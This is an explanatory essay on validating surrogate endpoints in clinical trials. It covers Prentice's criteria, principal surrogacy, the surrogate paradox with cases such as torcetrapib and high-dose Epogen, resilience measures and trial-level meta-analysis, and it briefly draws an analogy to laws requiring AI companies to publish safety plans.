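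Buyse and Molenberghs show this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients who were losing their sight to macular degeneration. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the marker was losing at least two lines within six months. The drug did harm, as 54 percent of patients on it reached the true endpoint, against 38 percent on placebo. The first three criteria were clearly met, and patients who met the marker had about 19 times the odds of reaching the true endpoint. The drug multiplied the odds of the true endpoint by 1.93 before adjustment for the marker and by 1.44 after. The adjusted effect was not significant (p = 0.34), so the marker passed all four criteria, but it left much of the harm unexplained. In a trial ten times as large with the same percentages, the remaining effect would have been clearly significant and the marker would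 have failed.

A hidden harm can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the drug in the invented trial also kills 2 in every 100 patients by another route, regardless of their marker, so that deaths fall from 22 to 16 percent. A trial with about 670 patients per arm would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, but only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the extra deaths among patients with the same marker. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 5,600 patients per arm.

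Researchers have kept using the rule anyway. A multiple sclerosis study, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, takes the fourth criterion to hold when the treatment effect "becomes statistically insignificant" after adjustment for the marker, though it also uses three methods that estimate how much of the effect the marker accounts for.

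### The proportion of the effect explained

The best-known of these estimates comes from Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*. If β is the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker, then

proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β

A marker that captures the whole treatment effect leaves β_S at zero and scores 1. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a marker only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its score was above some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75. This puts the burden of proof on the marker's supporters, and a small trial no longer helps them.

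They tried the method on a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. Over about seven years, 6.9 percent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8 percent on placebo. The drug's effect in log odds was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year and −0.131 afterwards, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. The 95 percent interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so cholesterol probably explained some of the benefit, but the trial could not show how much.

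The interval for the proportion explained is wide because the formula divides by β, the treatment effect on the outcome, which most trials measure imprecisely. Freedman and colleagues calculated that this effect should be at least four times its standard error. Statistical significance requires only about two, and reaching four takes roughly four times as many patients. Even then, a marker that explained the whole effect would have only about a 25 percent chance of being shown to explain at least three quarters of it. In data on advanced colorectal cancer that Molenberghs presents, the proportion explained was 0.51, with an interval from −4.97 to 5.99.

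As those limits suggest, the measure isn't a true proportion. It goes above 1 when β and β_S have opposite signs, which can happen if a treatment helps through the marker and does harm by another route. The drug with the hidden harm, for example, lowers deaths by 6 points overall but raises them by 2 points among patients with the same marker, so the proportion explained is 1 + 2/6, or 1.33. If the hidden harm were 4 points, the overall benefit would fall to 4 points and the score would rise to 2, so a reader who took a high score as reassurance would prefer the more dangerous drug.

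The share of the effect that a marker explains also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which a marker explains 0.5 of an effect measured in log odds but 0.73 of it in excess odds, and they admit that the choice of scale is often somewhat arbitrary. Measurement error can also make a perfect surrogate look incomplete. Cholesterol, for example, varies from day to day, so adjusting for a single reading removes too little of the effect.

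Buyse and Molenberghs concluded that the measure mixes two things that researchers should report separately. The "adjusted association" is how closely the marker and the true endpoint go together in individual patients, after allowing for treatment. The "relative effect" is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the marker. For eye chart scores, the adjusted association was 0.75, with a narrow interval from 0.69 to 0.82. The relative effect was 1.45, with an interval from −0.48 to 3.39, so it was unclear from the trial whether the two effects went in the same direction.

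To know whether a new treatment will work, a doctor needs the relative effect, and a single trial provides only one estimate of it. Molenberghs compares relying on that estimate to drawing a regression line through one point. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, take it as given that validation requires several trials.

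### Comparing each patient with themselves

The fourth criterion has another weakness, which more patients or more precise measurements would not fix. Randomisation makes the two arms of a trial alike, but the criterion compares treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value, which they get after treatment begins. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) explains that something unmeasured may affect both the marker and the outcome even in a randomised trial. General frailty is a likely example. In the invented trial, half of the treated patients with a good marker might have had a bad one without the drug. If those patients are frailer than the rest, the treated patients with a good marker will be frailer on average than the untreated patients with a good marker, and that difference can hide an effect of the drug.

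*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) summarises a remedy that Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002. Each patient has two potential marker values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two potential outcomes, T(0) and T(1). Frangakis and Rubin group patients by the pair S(0) and S(1). Treatment can't move a patient between groups, because the pair describes what would happen either way. Comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is therefore fair, as it would be within an age group.

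A marker is a principal surrogate if the treatment does not affect the distribution of outcomes among patients whose marker it does not change. In symbols, T(0) and T(1) have the same distribution among patients with S(0) = S(1) = s, for every value s. Frangakis and Rubin call the underlying requirement causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose marker it affects.

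The invented trial shows why this differs from Prentice's fourth criterion. Assume the drug makes nobody's marker worse, which leaves three groups of patients. The table gives two possible explanations of the trial, with the percentage who die without and with the drug.

| Patient's marker | Share of patients | Deaths, explanation A | Deaths, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with or without the drug | 40% | 10 → 10 | 10 → 5 |
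| Good only with the drug | 40% | 30 → 10 | 20 → 15 |
| Bad with or without the drug | 20% | 30 → 30 | 50 → 30 |
| All patients | 100% | 22 → 14 | 22 → 14 |

Under explanation A, all the benefit goes to patients whose marker improves, and the marker is a principal surrogate. Under explanation B, 6 of the 8 points of benefit come from patients whose marker the drug doesn't change, so the marker doesn't reflect most of the drug's effect. But B also meets Prentice's four criteria exactly. For example, untreated patients with a bad marker are a mixture of people with risks of 20 and 50 percent, and their average risk is 30 percent, the same as for treated patients with a bad marker.

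Principal surrogacy distinguishes explanations A and B in theory, but the trial data can't. Both explanations predict the same number of deaths for every combination of treatment and marker, and a larger trial would only measure those numbers more precisely. To choose between them, researchers would have to know what each patient's marker would have been in the other arm, which no one observes. They can add assumptions, but both explanations remain possible even if they assume that nobody's marker gets worse.

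A marker could satisfy causal necessity even if improving the marker did patients no good. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores (2016)* therefore pairs causal necessity with Gilbert and Hudgens's condition of causal sufficiency, under which a positive effect on the marker implies a positive effect on the outcome. Frangakis and Rubin instead added the requirement that the marker predict the outcome well in a later study that measures only the marker. Yin and colleagues cite counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim in which a marker is a principal surrogate but useless for prediction, and others in which it predicts reliably without being a principal surrogate.

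Both approaches compare groups, so a treatment that saves some patients and kills others can satisfy either. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a population for each criterion. In both populations, the treatment worsens nobody's marker and a better marker would harm nobody, but 23.5 percent of people do worse with the treatment than without it. In the example for Prentice's criterion, the treatment still raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. Changing just one figure in the invented trial makes the average effect harmful too.

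## How can an intervention improve the marker and worsen the outcome?

In the invented trial, a drug raised the share of patients with a good marker from 40 to 80 percent and cut deaths from 22 to 14 percent. Suppose the drug also adds 10 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death, through a mechanism that doesn't involve the marker. The marker improves as before, but 24 percent of treated patients die, compared with 22 percent of untreated ones.

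A doctor watching only the marker would not notice the harm, because the marker still predicts death among treated patients, whose risk is 20 percent with a good marker and 40 percent with a bad one. The drug improves the marker, and patients with a better marker are more likely to survive, but the drug causes more deaths than it prevents. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The proportion explained was above 1 when the hidden harm was smaller, but it is now negative. The drug raises deaths by 2 points overall and by 10 points among patients with the same marker, so the proportion is 1 − 10/2, or −4.

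A trial in kidney failure produced a similar result. Patients with this disease often have too few red blood cells. Doctors track this with the hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes the Normal Hematocrit Trial, which compared a standard and a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates red cell production, in 1,233 patients. Patients with a hematocrit 10 points higher had about a 30 percent lower risk of death, and the high dose raised the hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose. In a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Thomas Fleming said that one would therefore expect at least 25 percent fewer deaths. Instead, 38 more patients died or had a heart attack on the high dose,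 a 30 percent higher rate than on the standard dose.

### Four ways a marker can mislead

In 1996 the biostatisticians Fleming and David DeMets explained such failures by tracing how a disease and its treatment affect a patient. The marker may not cause the outcome, or the treatment may act on only one of several causes. The treatment may work by a path that does not involve the marker, or it may have other effects on the patient.

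A marker can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass the virus to their babies, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the baby's risk. Fleming and Powers argue that giving the mother interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would raise her CD4 count without protecting the baby. A drug that kept the amount of virus low would be more likely to work.

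Something similar seems to have happened with fluoride, which doctors hoped would prevent fractures in women with osteoporosis. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* summarises a double-blind trial that randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women to fluoride or placebo, with calcium for everyone. Fluoride increased bone density by 35 percent in the spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thigh bone. Yet women on fluoride had no fewer spine fractures (163, compared with 136 on placebo) and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72, compared with 24). The added bone was probably of poor quality. This case is less clear-cut than the CD4 count, because density normally contributes to bone strength.

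A marker can also mislead when it is a real cause of the outcome but misses other important causes. In a Swedish trial, all the children received diphtheria and tetanus vaccine, plus one of two whooping cough vaccines or a placebo. According to Fleming and Powers, the SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced more of two leading types of antibody than the Aventis Pasteur vaccine, but it cut whooping cough cases by only 58 percent (95 percent interval 51 to 66), compared with 85 percent (81 to 89) for the Aventis vaccine. This is most likely because the Aventis vaccine also contained other components of the bacterium, which provoked immune responses that the two antibody tests did not measure. Judging by the antibodies alone would have correctly favored vaccination but led to the choice of the less effective vaccine.

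Timing can cause the same kind of error. Doctors treat many heart attacks with drugs that dissolve the clot blocking an artery, and restoring blood flow is clearly on the path to survival. In the RAPID II trial, the new drug reteplase restored good flow within 60 minutes in 51 percent of patients, compared with 37 percent on the older drug alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, a slightly higher share died within 30 days on reteplase (7.43 percent) than on alteplase (7.22 percent). Researchers then went back to RAPID II and found that at 30 minutes, 27 percent of patients on reteplase had good flow, compared with 39 percent on alteplase. Fleming and Powers use the case to show that researchers may pick the right path without knowing how large an effect on it patients need, or how long that effect must last.

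The opposite can also happen, where a drug improves the outcome without improving the marker. Gamma interferon protected patients with chronic granulomatous disease but did not improve the killing of bacteria. The investigators nearly missed this benefit because they had planned to judge the drug by bacterial killing, to avoid giving half of the children three placebo injections a week. They then worried that the marker might be misleading, and ran a 12-month trial that counted serious infections instead. Fleming speculated that the drug might have killed bacteria at a level the test could not detect, or helped patients absorb antibiotics.

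The most dangerous case is a treatment that improves the marker but also does unrelated damage. The drug torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between HDL and LDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* reports a double-blind trial, ILLUMINATE, in which 15,067 patients took the statin atorvastatin either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent, both apparent improvements. But the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25 percent higher than on atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 119 percent). The investigators stopped the trial early.

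Torcetrapib had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and disturbed the balance of blood salts. Fleming and Powers suspect that it acted on the hormones that control blood pressure. In a later analysis, the extra deaths were concentrated in patients whose blood salts had changed most, which fits this explanation. Still, the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

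A later trial of evacetrapib, another CETP blocker, helps to separate the two possibilities. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues) reports that the drug also improved cholesterol readings, but after about two years 12.9 percent of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8 percent on placebo had had a major cardiovascular event. So torcetrapib's harm probably came from something specific to that drug. But since evacetrapib didn't reduce major events, the trial also suggests that torcetrapib wouldn't have helped patients even if it had been safe.

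Harm can be much harder to explain when the intervention is a strategy rather than a single drug. ACCORD tested whether people with type 2 diabetes would do better if doctors brought their blood sugar close to normal. *Hypertension 2008* (European Society of Hypertension, 2008) reports that investigators randomly assigned 10,251 patients to one of two targets for glycated hemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The intensive target was below 6.0 percent, and the standard target was 7.0 to 7.9 percent. According to *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, the investigators ended the intensive treatment early because 257 patients in that group (about 5 percent) had died, compared with 203 (about 4 percent) in the standard group. Major cardiovascular events were slightly less common with intensive treatment (352 versus 371), but chance could explain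 that difference.

The evidence of harm in ACCORD is weaker than in CAST, since the 95 percent interval for the increase in the death rate runs from 1 to 46 percent. The cause is also unclear. Intensive treatment led to more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, which Fleming and Powers mention as a possible cause. Patients were also taking heavy combinations of drugs, any of which might have done damage. Or perhaps blood sugar is a useful marker, but doctors lowered it too far for people with long-standing diabetes. Fleming and Powers still accept glycated hemoglobin as a validated surrogate for long-term damage to small blood vessels, as long as the treatment is safe in other respects.

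### Harm without a side effect

Patients may benefit less than expected if a treatment improves a marker that isn't a cause of the outcome, or acts on only one of several causes, but this alone doesn't make them worse off. Fleming and DeMets's scheme explains harm only by adding a separate harmful effect of the treatment. Later statisticians found that a treatment can do harm even when all its effects pass through a marker that does protect people.

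Chen, Geng and Jia gave the surrogate paradox a formal definition in 2007, which Yin and colleagues restate. It uses the average causal effect, or ACE, which is the share of people who would have a good result if everyone received something, minus the share if nobody did. As before, Z is the treatment, S the marker and T the true endpoint, and here a higher value of S or T is better. The paradox occurs when

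ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → T) > 0, but ACE(Z → T) < 0

This definition is stricter than the usual informal one because it requires the marker to cause better outcomes on average, not just correlate with them.

In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions for anyone considering a surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome other than through the marker? Might the marker and the outcome be correlated only because they share a cause? Might the people whose marker the treatment changes be different from the people whose outcome depends on the marker? A researcher who can answer "probably not" to all three has some reason to trust the surrogate, though the answers are a matter of judgement.

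The only problem in the opening example is a direct effect. Shared causes of the marker and the outcome are harder to see. In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, healthier patients may have responded better to Epogen and also lived longer. A higher hematocrit would then be correlated with survival in both arms even if raising it did no good, or if thicker blood made clots more likely. Randomisation does not solve this, as the example of frail patients showed. Fleming and Powers blame an effect of the drug that the hematocrit did not capture. They may be right, but the correlation would look the same under either explanation.

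Another invented drug, which has no direct effect on survival, illustrates the third source. For 60 percent of patients, the marker is irrelevant to survival. For the other 40 percent, a good marker raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points. The drug improves the marker in the first group and worsens it in the second.

| | Marker irrelevant (60% of patients) | Marker matters (40% of patients) | All patients |
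|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a good marker, without → with the drug | 30 → 80% | 60 → 35% | 42 → 62% |
| Survival if the marker is bad → good | 80 → 80% | 50 → 90% | 68 → 84% |
| Survival, without → with the drug | 80 → 80% | 74 → 64% | 77.6 → 73.6% |

The drug causes 4 more deaths per 100 patients because it worsens the marker in the only patients whose survival depends on it. Yet it raises the share of good markers by 20 points on average, and a good marker raises survival by an average of 16 points. Multiplying these averages would suggest that the drug saves about 3 patients per 100. Yin and colleagues note that, for a yes-or-no marker and outcome, this method is exactly right if the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker and no unmeasured factor influences both marker and outcome. In this example, the unmeasured factor is which group a patient belongs to.

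A trial that measured survival as well as the marker would reveal the harm. Among patients with a bad marker, 72 percent survive without the drug and 59 percent with it, so Prentice's fourth criterion fails. These survival rates differ only because the drug changes which patients have a bad marker, but researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the drug is toxic.

Chen, Geng and Jia's own example has the same structure, with more extreme numbers. They imagined a heart drug given to two groups of patients. In the first group, which makes up 70 percent of patients, survival hardly depends on the marker, and the drug gives almost everyone a good one. In the second group, survival depends almost completely on the marker, and the drug reduces the share of patients with a good one from 98 to 79 percent. Across both groups, the share with a good marker rises by 62 percentage points, but survival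 falls by 5 points.

They used antiarrhythmic drugs to illustrate this explanation, but a direct effect fits CAST much better. Its investigators randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats had largely disappeared on one of the drugs, so few of the deaths are likely to have been among patients whose marker got worse.

The arithmetic isn't specific to medicine, so by extrapolation the same thing could happen with a law that requires AI companies to publish their safety plans. Suppose most companies write better plans, but their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The few companies with the most powerful systems replace firm commitments with vague ones to avoid being held to a published promise. The average plan would improve while the danger grew, even though a good plan does reduce the danger at any company that poses one. Someone judging the law would need to look at the most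 dangerous companies separately, instead of counting how many companies had improved their plans.

### What would rule the paradox out?

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, which it credits to a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. As before, S(1) and T(1) are the values with the treatment, and S(0) and T(0) are the values without it.

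| Condition | In symbols, for every s and t |
|---|---|
| 1. In each arm, patients with a better marker do at least as well | P(T(z) > t ∣ S(z) = s) does not fall as s rises |
| 2. The treatment shifts the whole range of marker values upwards, or leaves it alone | P(S(1) > s) ≥ P(S(0) > s) |
| 3. Among patients with the same marker, treated ones do at least as well | P(T(1) > t ∣ S(1) = s) ≥ P(T(0) > t ∣ S(0) = s) |

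The proof turns the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. The first step gives the untreated patients the marker values of the treated ones. By condition 2 this moves the marker upwards, and by condition 1 an upward move cannot make outcomes worse. The second step replaces the untreated patients' risk at each marker value with the treated patients' risk. By condition 3 this can't make outcomes worse either, so the treated group must do at least as well as the untreated group.

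Condition 2 requires more than a better average. A drug could raise the average marker while leaving more patients with dangerously low values, and those patients might account for all the deaths. Condition 1 would fail if pushing a marker past a certain point started to do harm, as some suspect happened in ACCORD. Both of the invented drugs that cause extra deaths satisfy conditions 1 and 2 but break condition 3, although only one of them has a direct effect.

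A treatment that fails a condition deserves a closer look, but the failure doesn't prove that the treatment does more harm than good. The invented drug with 2 points of hidden harm fails condition 3 but still saves lives overall.

Checking condition 3 is circular in the same way as checking Prentice's criteria, because researchers need outcomes for treated patients. Yin and colleagues found a test that avoids this. It uses the marker results from the new trial, earlier data on both marker and outcome for patients on the comparison treatment, and an estimate of the marker's average effect on the outcome, which they call γ. It assumes that the treatment has no direct effect. Knowing that γ is positive is not enough to exclude the paradox, but a large enough γ is. When S and T are each either good (1) or bad (0), γ must be larger than the smaller of these two quantities:

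2 × P(T = 1, S = 1 ∣ Z = 0) + P(T = 0, S = 0 ∣ Z = 0)

P(S = 0 ∣ Z = 1) + P(T = 1, S = 1 ∣ Z = 0)

If γ is too low, the same data could always have come from a population in which the treatment does harm, so no analysis of those data alone could rule this out.

This test is hard to pass. In the original invented trial, without any hidden harm, the two quantities are 0.90 and 0.56, so a good marker would have to raise survival by more than 56 points. Survival differs by only 20 points between patients with good and bad markers. The results in the untreated arm rule out a marker effect above 54 points, so this drug could never pass, even though it saves 8 patients in every 100. Without further assumptions, a marker can be used to rule out harm from a treatment only when the marker almost completely determines the outcome.

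### How different can the next trial be?

In practice, researchers accept a marker because it worked in earlier trials and then rely on it in a new one, which Fleming calls "bridging". For example, lipids had predicted the benefits of statins, and companies then used them to judge torcetrapib. Bridging can fail because the new treatment has new side effects. Fleming and Powers warn that it can also fail if the treatment differs from the old one in the size or duration of its effect on the path the marker measures, or in its effects on other paths to the disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* adds that passing the standard statistical tests doesn't fully rule out the paradox.

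*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) therefore examines how much the link between marker and outcome would have to change before a treatment that looked good on the marker became harmful. The invented trial roughly illustrates the method. The drug saves 8 patients in every 100, so it would do net harm in a new trial if treated patients' risk at every marker value were more than 8 percentage points higher than before, with everything else the same. If such shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of harm is about 2 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points and about 16 percent with a standard deviation of 8.

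Hsiao and colleagues allow for more complicated changes. From the old trial, they estimate two curves showing the average outcome at each marker value, one for treated patients and one for untreated. They generate hundreds of random variations on these curves and use each pair to predict outcomes from the marker values in the new trial. The "resilience probability" is the share of predictions in which the treatment does harm. The name is confusing, since a high value means that the conclusion is fragile. They also report a "resilience bound", a low percentile of the predicted effects, and a "resilience set", which contains all the assumptions about variation for which that bound stays at or above zero.

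This method was tried on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The marker was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The analysis used both measurements from 830 patients in the older trial, but only the CD4 counts of 352 patients in the other. The resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound, at the tenth percentile, was 0.41, so harm seemed unlikely. However, the amount of virus is itself a laboratory measurement, so the example doesn't test whether CD4 counts can predict deaths.

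The answer also depends on two numbers the researcher has to choose, one for how far the new curves may depart from the old ones and one for how smooth those departures are. Smooth departures are more dangerous because they push many patients' outcomes in the same direction, whereas short wiggles tend to cancel out. In the HIV example, the bound became negative when Hsiao and colleagues allowed departures about twice as large and considerably smoother. They acknowledge that a single earlier trial can't show which settings are realistic. The method is therefore most useful for finding how much the curves could change before a conclusion no longer holds, and less useful for estimating the probability of harm.

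With several earlier trials, researchers can estimate how much the curves usually vary. Hsiao and Parast (2026) do this in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, and in most of their simulations with ten earlier trials, the estimated risk was close to the true one. But the estimate could depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. In one simulation where the true chance of harm was 8 percent, the method estimated 8 percent using flexible curves and 84 percent using straight lines.

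Their test on real patients is less convincing. They took data comparing two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol, and treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial. The marker was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome was a longer one. They set aside two psychiatrists, one whose patients had shown the surrogate paradox and one whose patients had improved more on risperidone by both measures. They then used the other 26 to estimate the risk of the paradox for those two. The estimated risk, or resilience probability, was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose patients had shown the paradox and 0.02 for the other.

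Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell the two situations apart. But the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the gap between the estimates, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the estimates were accurate, a 15 percent risk might not have stopped anyone from trusting the marker. The paradox itself may also have been due to chance, because some psychiatrists had as few as six patients on each drug.

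Another approach is to discount the marker in advance. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem with principal surrogates, that different patterns of individual benefit and harm can fit the same trial. Its method considers a wide range of these patterns and chooses the way of using the marker that does best in the worst case. When the data do not rule out that the marker improves in patients who get worse, the method gives the marker less weight, and in the extreme ignores it.

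This caution makes the method somewhat less accurate when the marker would have been a good guide. The method also protects against only some of the dangers. Liu and colleagues allow a new population to have a different mix of patients, but assume that patients with the same characteristics would respond as before. A drug like torcetrapib, with a new side effect, would violate that assumption.

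## How does medicine test a marker, and how often does it pass?

One trial can't show whether a treatment's effect on the marker reliably predicts its effect on the true endpoint, so statisticians prefer to estimate the trial-level association between the two effects from many trials that measured both outcomes.

### Comparing the effects of many trials

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed a model for this in 1997, which Weir and Taylor summarise. Each trial i supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the marker (γᵢ) and its effect on the true endpoint (θᵢ). The model fits a straight line to these pairs:

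θᵢ = α + βγᵢ + error, where the error has variance τ²

For a good surrogate, the intercept α is zero, so a treatment that does not change the marker should not change the outcome either. The slope β is not zero, so the size of the effect on the marker helps predict the effect on the outcome. The variance τ² measures how far trials fall from the line, and it is zero for a perfect surrogate.

Researchers usually report the fit as R², the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that effects on the marker account for. R² is the square of the trial-level correlation, so the correlation of 0.57 between tumour shrinkage and survival on checkpoint inhibitors gives an R² of only about 0.32.

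An invented example shows how a marker can predict individual patients' outcomes very well and still be useless for comparing drugs. Suppose researchers run five trials of older drugs and five of newer ones, all large enough that chance doesn't affect the results. Without treatment, 40 percent of patients have a good marker and 22 percent die. Each row pairs an older drug with a newer one that has the same effect on the marker.

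| Extra patients with a good marker, per 100 | Deaths prevented per 100, older drug | Deaths prevented per 100, newer drug | Death rate on the newer drug, good marker / bad marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 7% / 27% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 13% / 33% |
| 30 | 5 | 6 | 10% / 30% |
| 40 | 8 | 1 | 17% / 37% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 15% / 35% |

For all ten drugs, patients with a bad marker are 20 percentage points more likely to die than patients with a good one. But R² is 0.97 for the older drugs and zero for the newer ones, because the newer drugs have large direct effects that differ from drug to drug. The newer drug in the first row prevents 3 deaths per 100 patients without changing the marker, while the one in the fourth row causes 7.

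Similarly, doctors often give breast cancer patients drugs before surgery, and some patients have no cancer left by the time of the operation. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose cancer had disappeared relapsed, got worse or died at less than half the rate of the others. But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95 percent interval 0 to 0.25), so the number of additional tumours a drug cleared barely helped predict its effect on those later events.

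Direct effects and shared causes could both explain this, but Buyse and colleagues think the most important explanation is arguably a third one, that doctors react to the marker. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, and it works, a drug that clears fewer tumours may lead to the same survival as one that clears more. The trial-level association can then vanish even if clearing a tumour does prolong life.

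### Fitting the line to real trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, showed how to estimate the patient-level and trial-level associations together from individual patients' records. They tried the method on four trials that compared two drug combinations in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as the marker. Four points are too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a small trial, which gave them 50 units. R² was 0.89 at the patient level and 0.94 for treatment effects at the trial level.

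They also used data from the hospitals in the larger trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. They predicted from the marker that adding a third drug would lengthen survival by about 19 percent in one trial and 11 percent in the other. The observed increases were about 15 and 3 percent. This is encouraging, but neither prediction was precise enough to rule out the possibility that the third drug had no benefit.

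The eye chart marker for macular degeneration failed the same test, although its yes-or-no form had passed all four of Prentice's criteria. Across 36 hospitals, R² was 0.69 for treatment effects and 0.48 for individual patients, and the team judged both too low.

Real trials only estimate the two effects, and chance errors in the estimates can create an association that isn't there. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten screening trials with 20,000 people in each arm. The marker was the number of cancers found at a late stage. In one simulation, screening changed neither late-stage cancers nor deaths, yet the usual regression found a significant association in 94 of 100 runs. This happened because most deaths come from late-stage cancers, so an arm that happens to have fewer of these will usually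 have fewer deaths.

The ovarian cancer result could be inflated in the same way, because some hospitals had only two patients. A model that allows for such errors gave a similar R², 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

Chance can also make a valid marker appear to fail. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) reports simulations in which the marker was valid by design. The simulated trials had a 76 percent chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancer, but only a 37 percent chance of detecting one on deaths. A large British trial of ovarian cancer screening found fewer of the most advanced cancers but no fall in deaths. A single result of this kind can't prove that the marker fails, though critics often cite it as proof. Long and colleagues reanalysed the ovarian screening trials and concluded that they provide little information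 about the marker either way.

### How large an effect on the marker is enough?

A doctor can't tell from a high R² whether a particular drug will help. To address this, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed finding the smallest effect on the marker that would predict a real benefit. Researchers draw a prediction interval around the regression line, which is the range where the next trial's true effect should fall 95 percent of the time. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest marker effect for which the whole interval lies on the side of benefit.

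For the older drugs in the invented example, the line is

deaths prevented per 100 = 0.2 × extra patients with a good marker − 0.6

A drug that gives 10 extra patients per 100 a good marker should prevent 1.4 deaths, but the interval runs from about −1.1 to 3.9, so the drug might do harm. At 15 extra patients, the prediction is 2.4 deaths prevented, with an interval from 0 to 4.8. The threshold, meaning the smallest effect on the marker for which the interval excludes harm, is therefore about 15. The newer drugs have no threshold, because a larger effect on the marker doesn't predict a larger benefit.

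Thresholds can be hard to meet in practice. *Meta-analyses of randomized controlled trials show suboptimal validity of surrogate outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2015) analysed 101 drug trials in advanced colorectal cancer. For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.8, so a drug had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least a fifth before one could predict that it would prolong life at all.

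### Judging a new drug by old trials

Stuart Baker, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, has proposed five criteria for using past trials to judge a new one from its marker alone.

1. The prediction should not require too many extra patients. A trial may need few patients to show that the marker has moved, but predicting the true endpoint adds the uncertainty of the line. Investigators have to decide whether the time saved is worth the larger trial.
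2. The predictions should differ clearly. Between the smallest and largest marker effects in past trials, the predicted benefit should change by more than the width of the prediction band at the median marker effect.
3. The new treatment should work by a similar biological mechanism to the old ones.
4. Patients should get similar further treatment after doctors have seen the marker.
5. There should be little risk of serious side effects that appear only after researchers have measured the marker.

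In the invented example, the older drugs easily meet the second criterion and the newer ones fail it. But researchers could only learn that the newer drugs fail by running trials that count deaths. Suppose they had results only for the older drugs when they tested the newer drug in the fourth row, which gives 40 extra patients per 100 a good marker. The line would predict 7.4 deaths prevented, with an interval from about 5 to 10, but the drug prevents only one.

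The interval was too narrow because it reflected only how much the older drugs differed from one another. Drugs that act in the same way tend to share side effects, so their results may lie close to a line no matter how many of them researchers test. A drug from a new class can have direct effects that the old trials could not have revealed. The third criterion is meant to guard against this, but like the last two, it relies on judgement about biology. The fifth is especially hard to judge because investigators who stop a trial once they have the marker result will not see later harm.

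### The same marker in two cancers

Progression-free survival is the standard example of a marker that is valid in one disease but not in another. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster drug development, describes it as highly predictive of survival in advanced colorectal cancer but of little validity in breast cancer.

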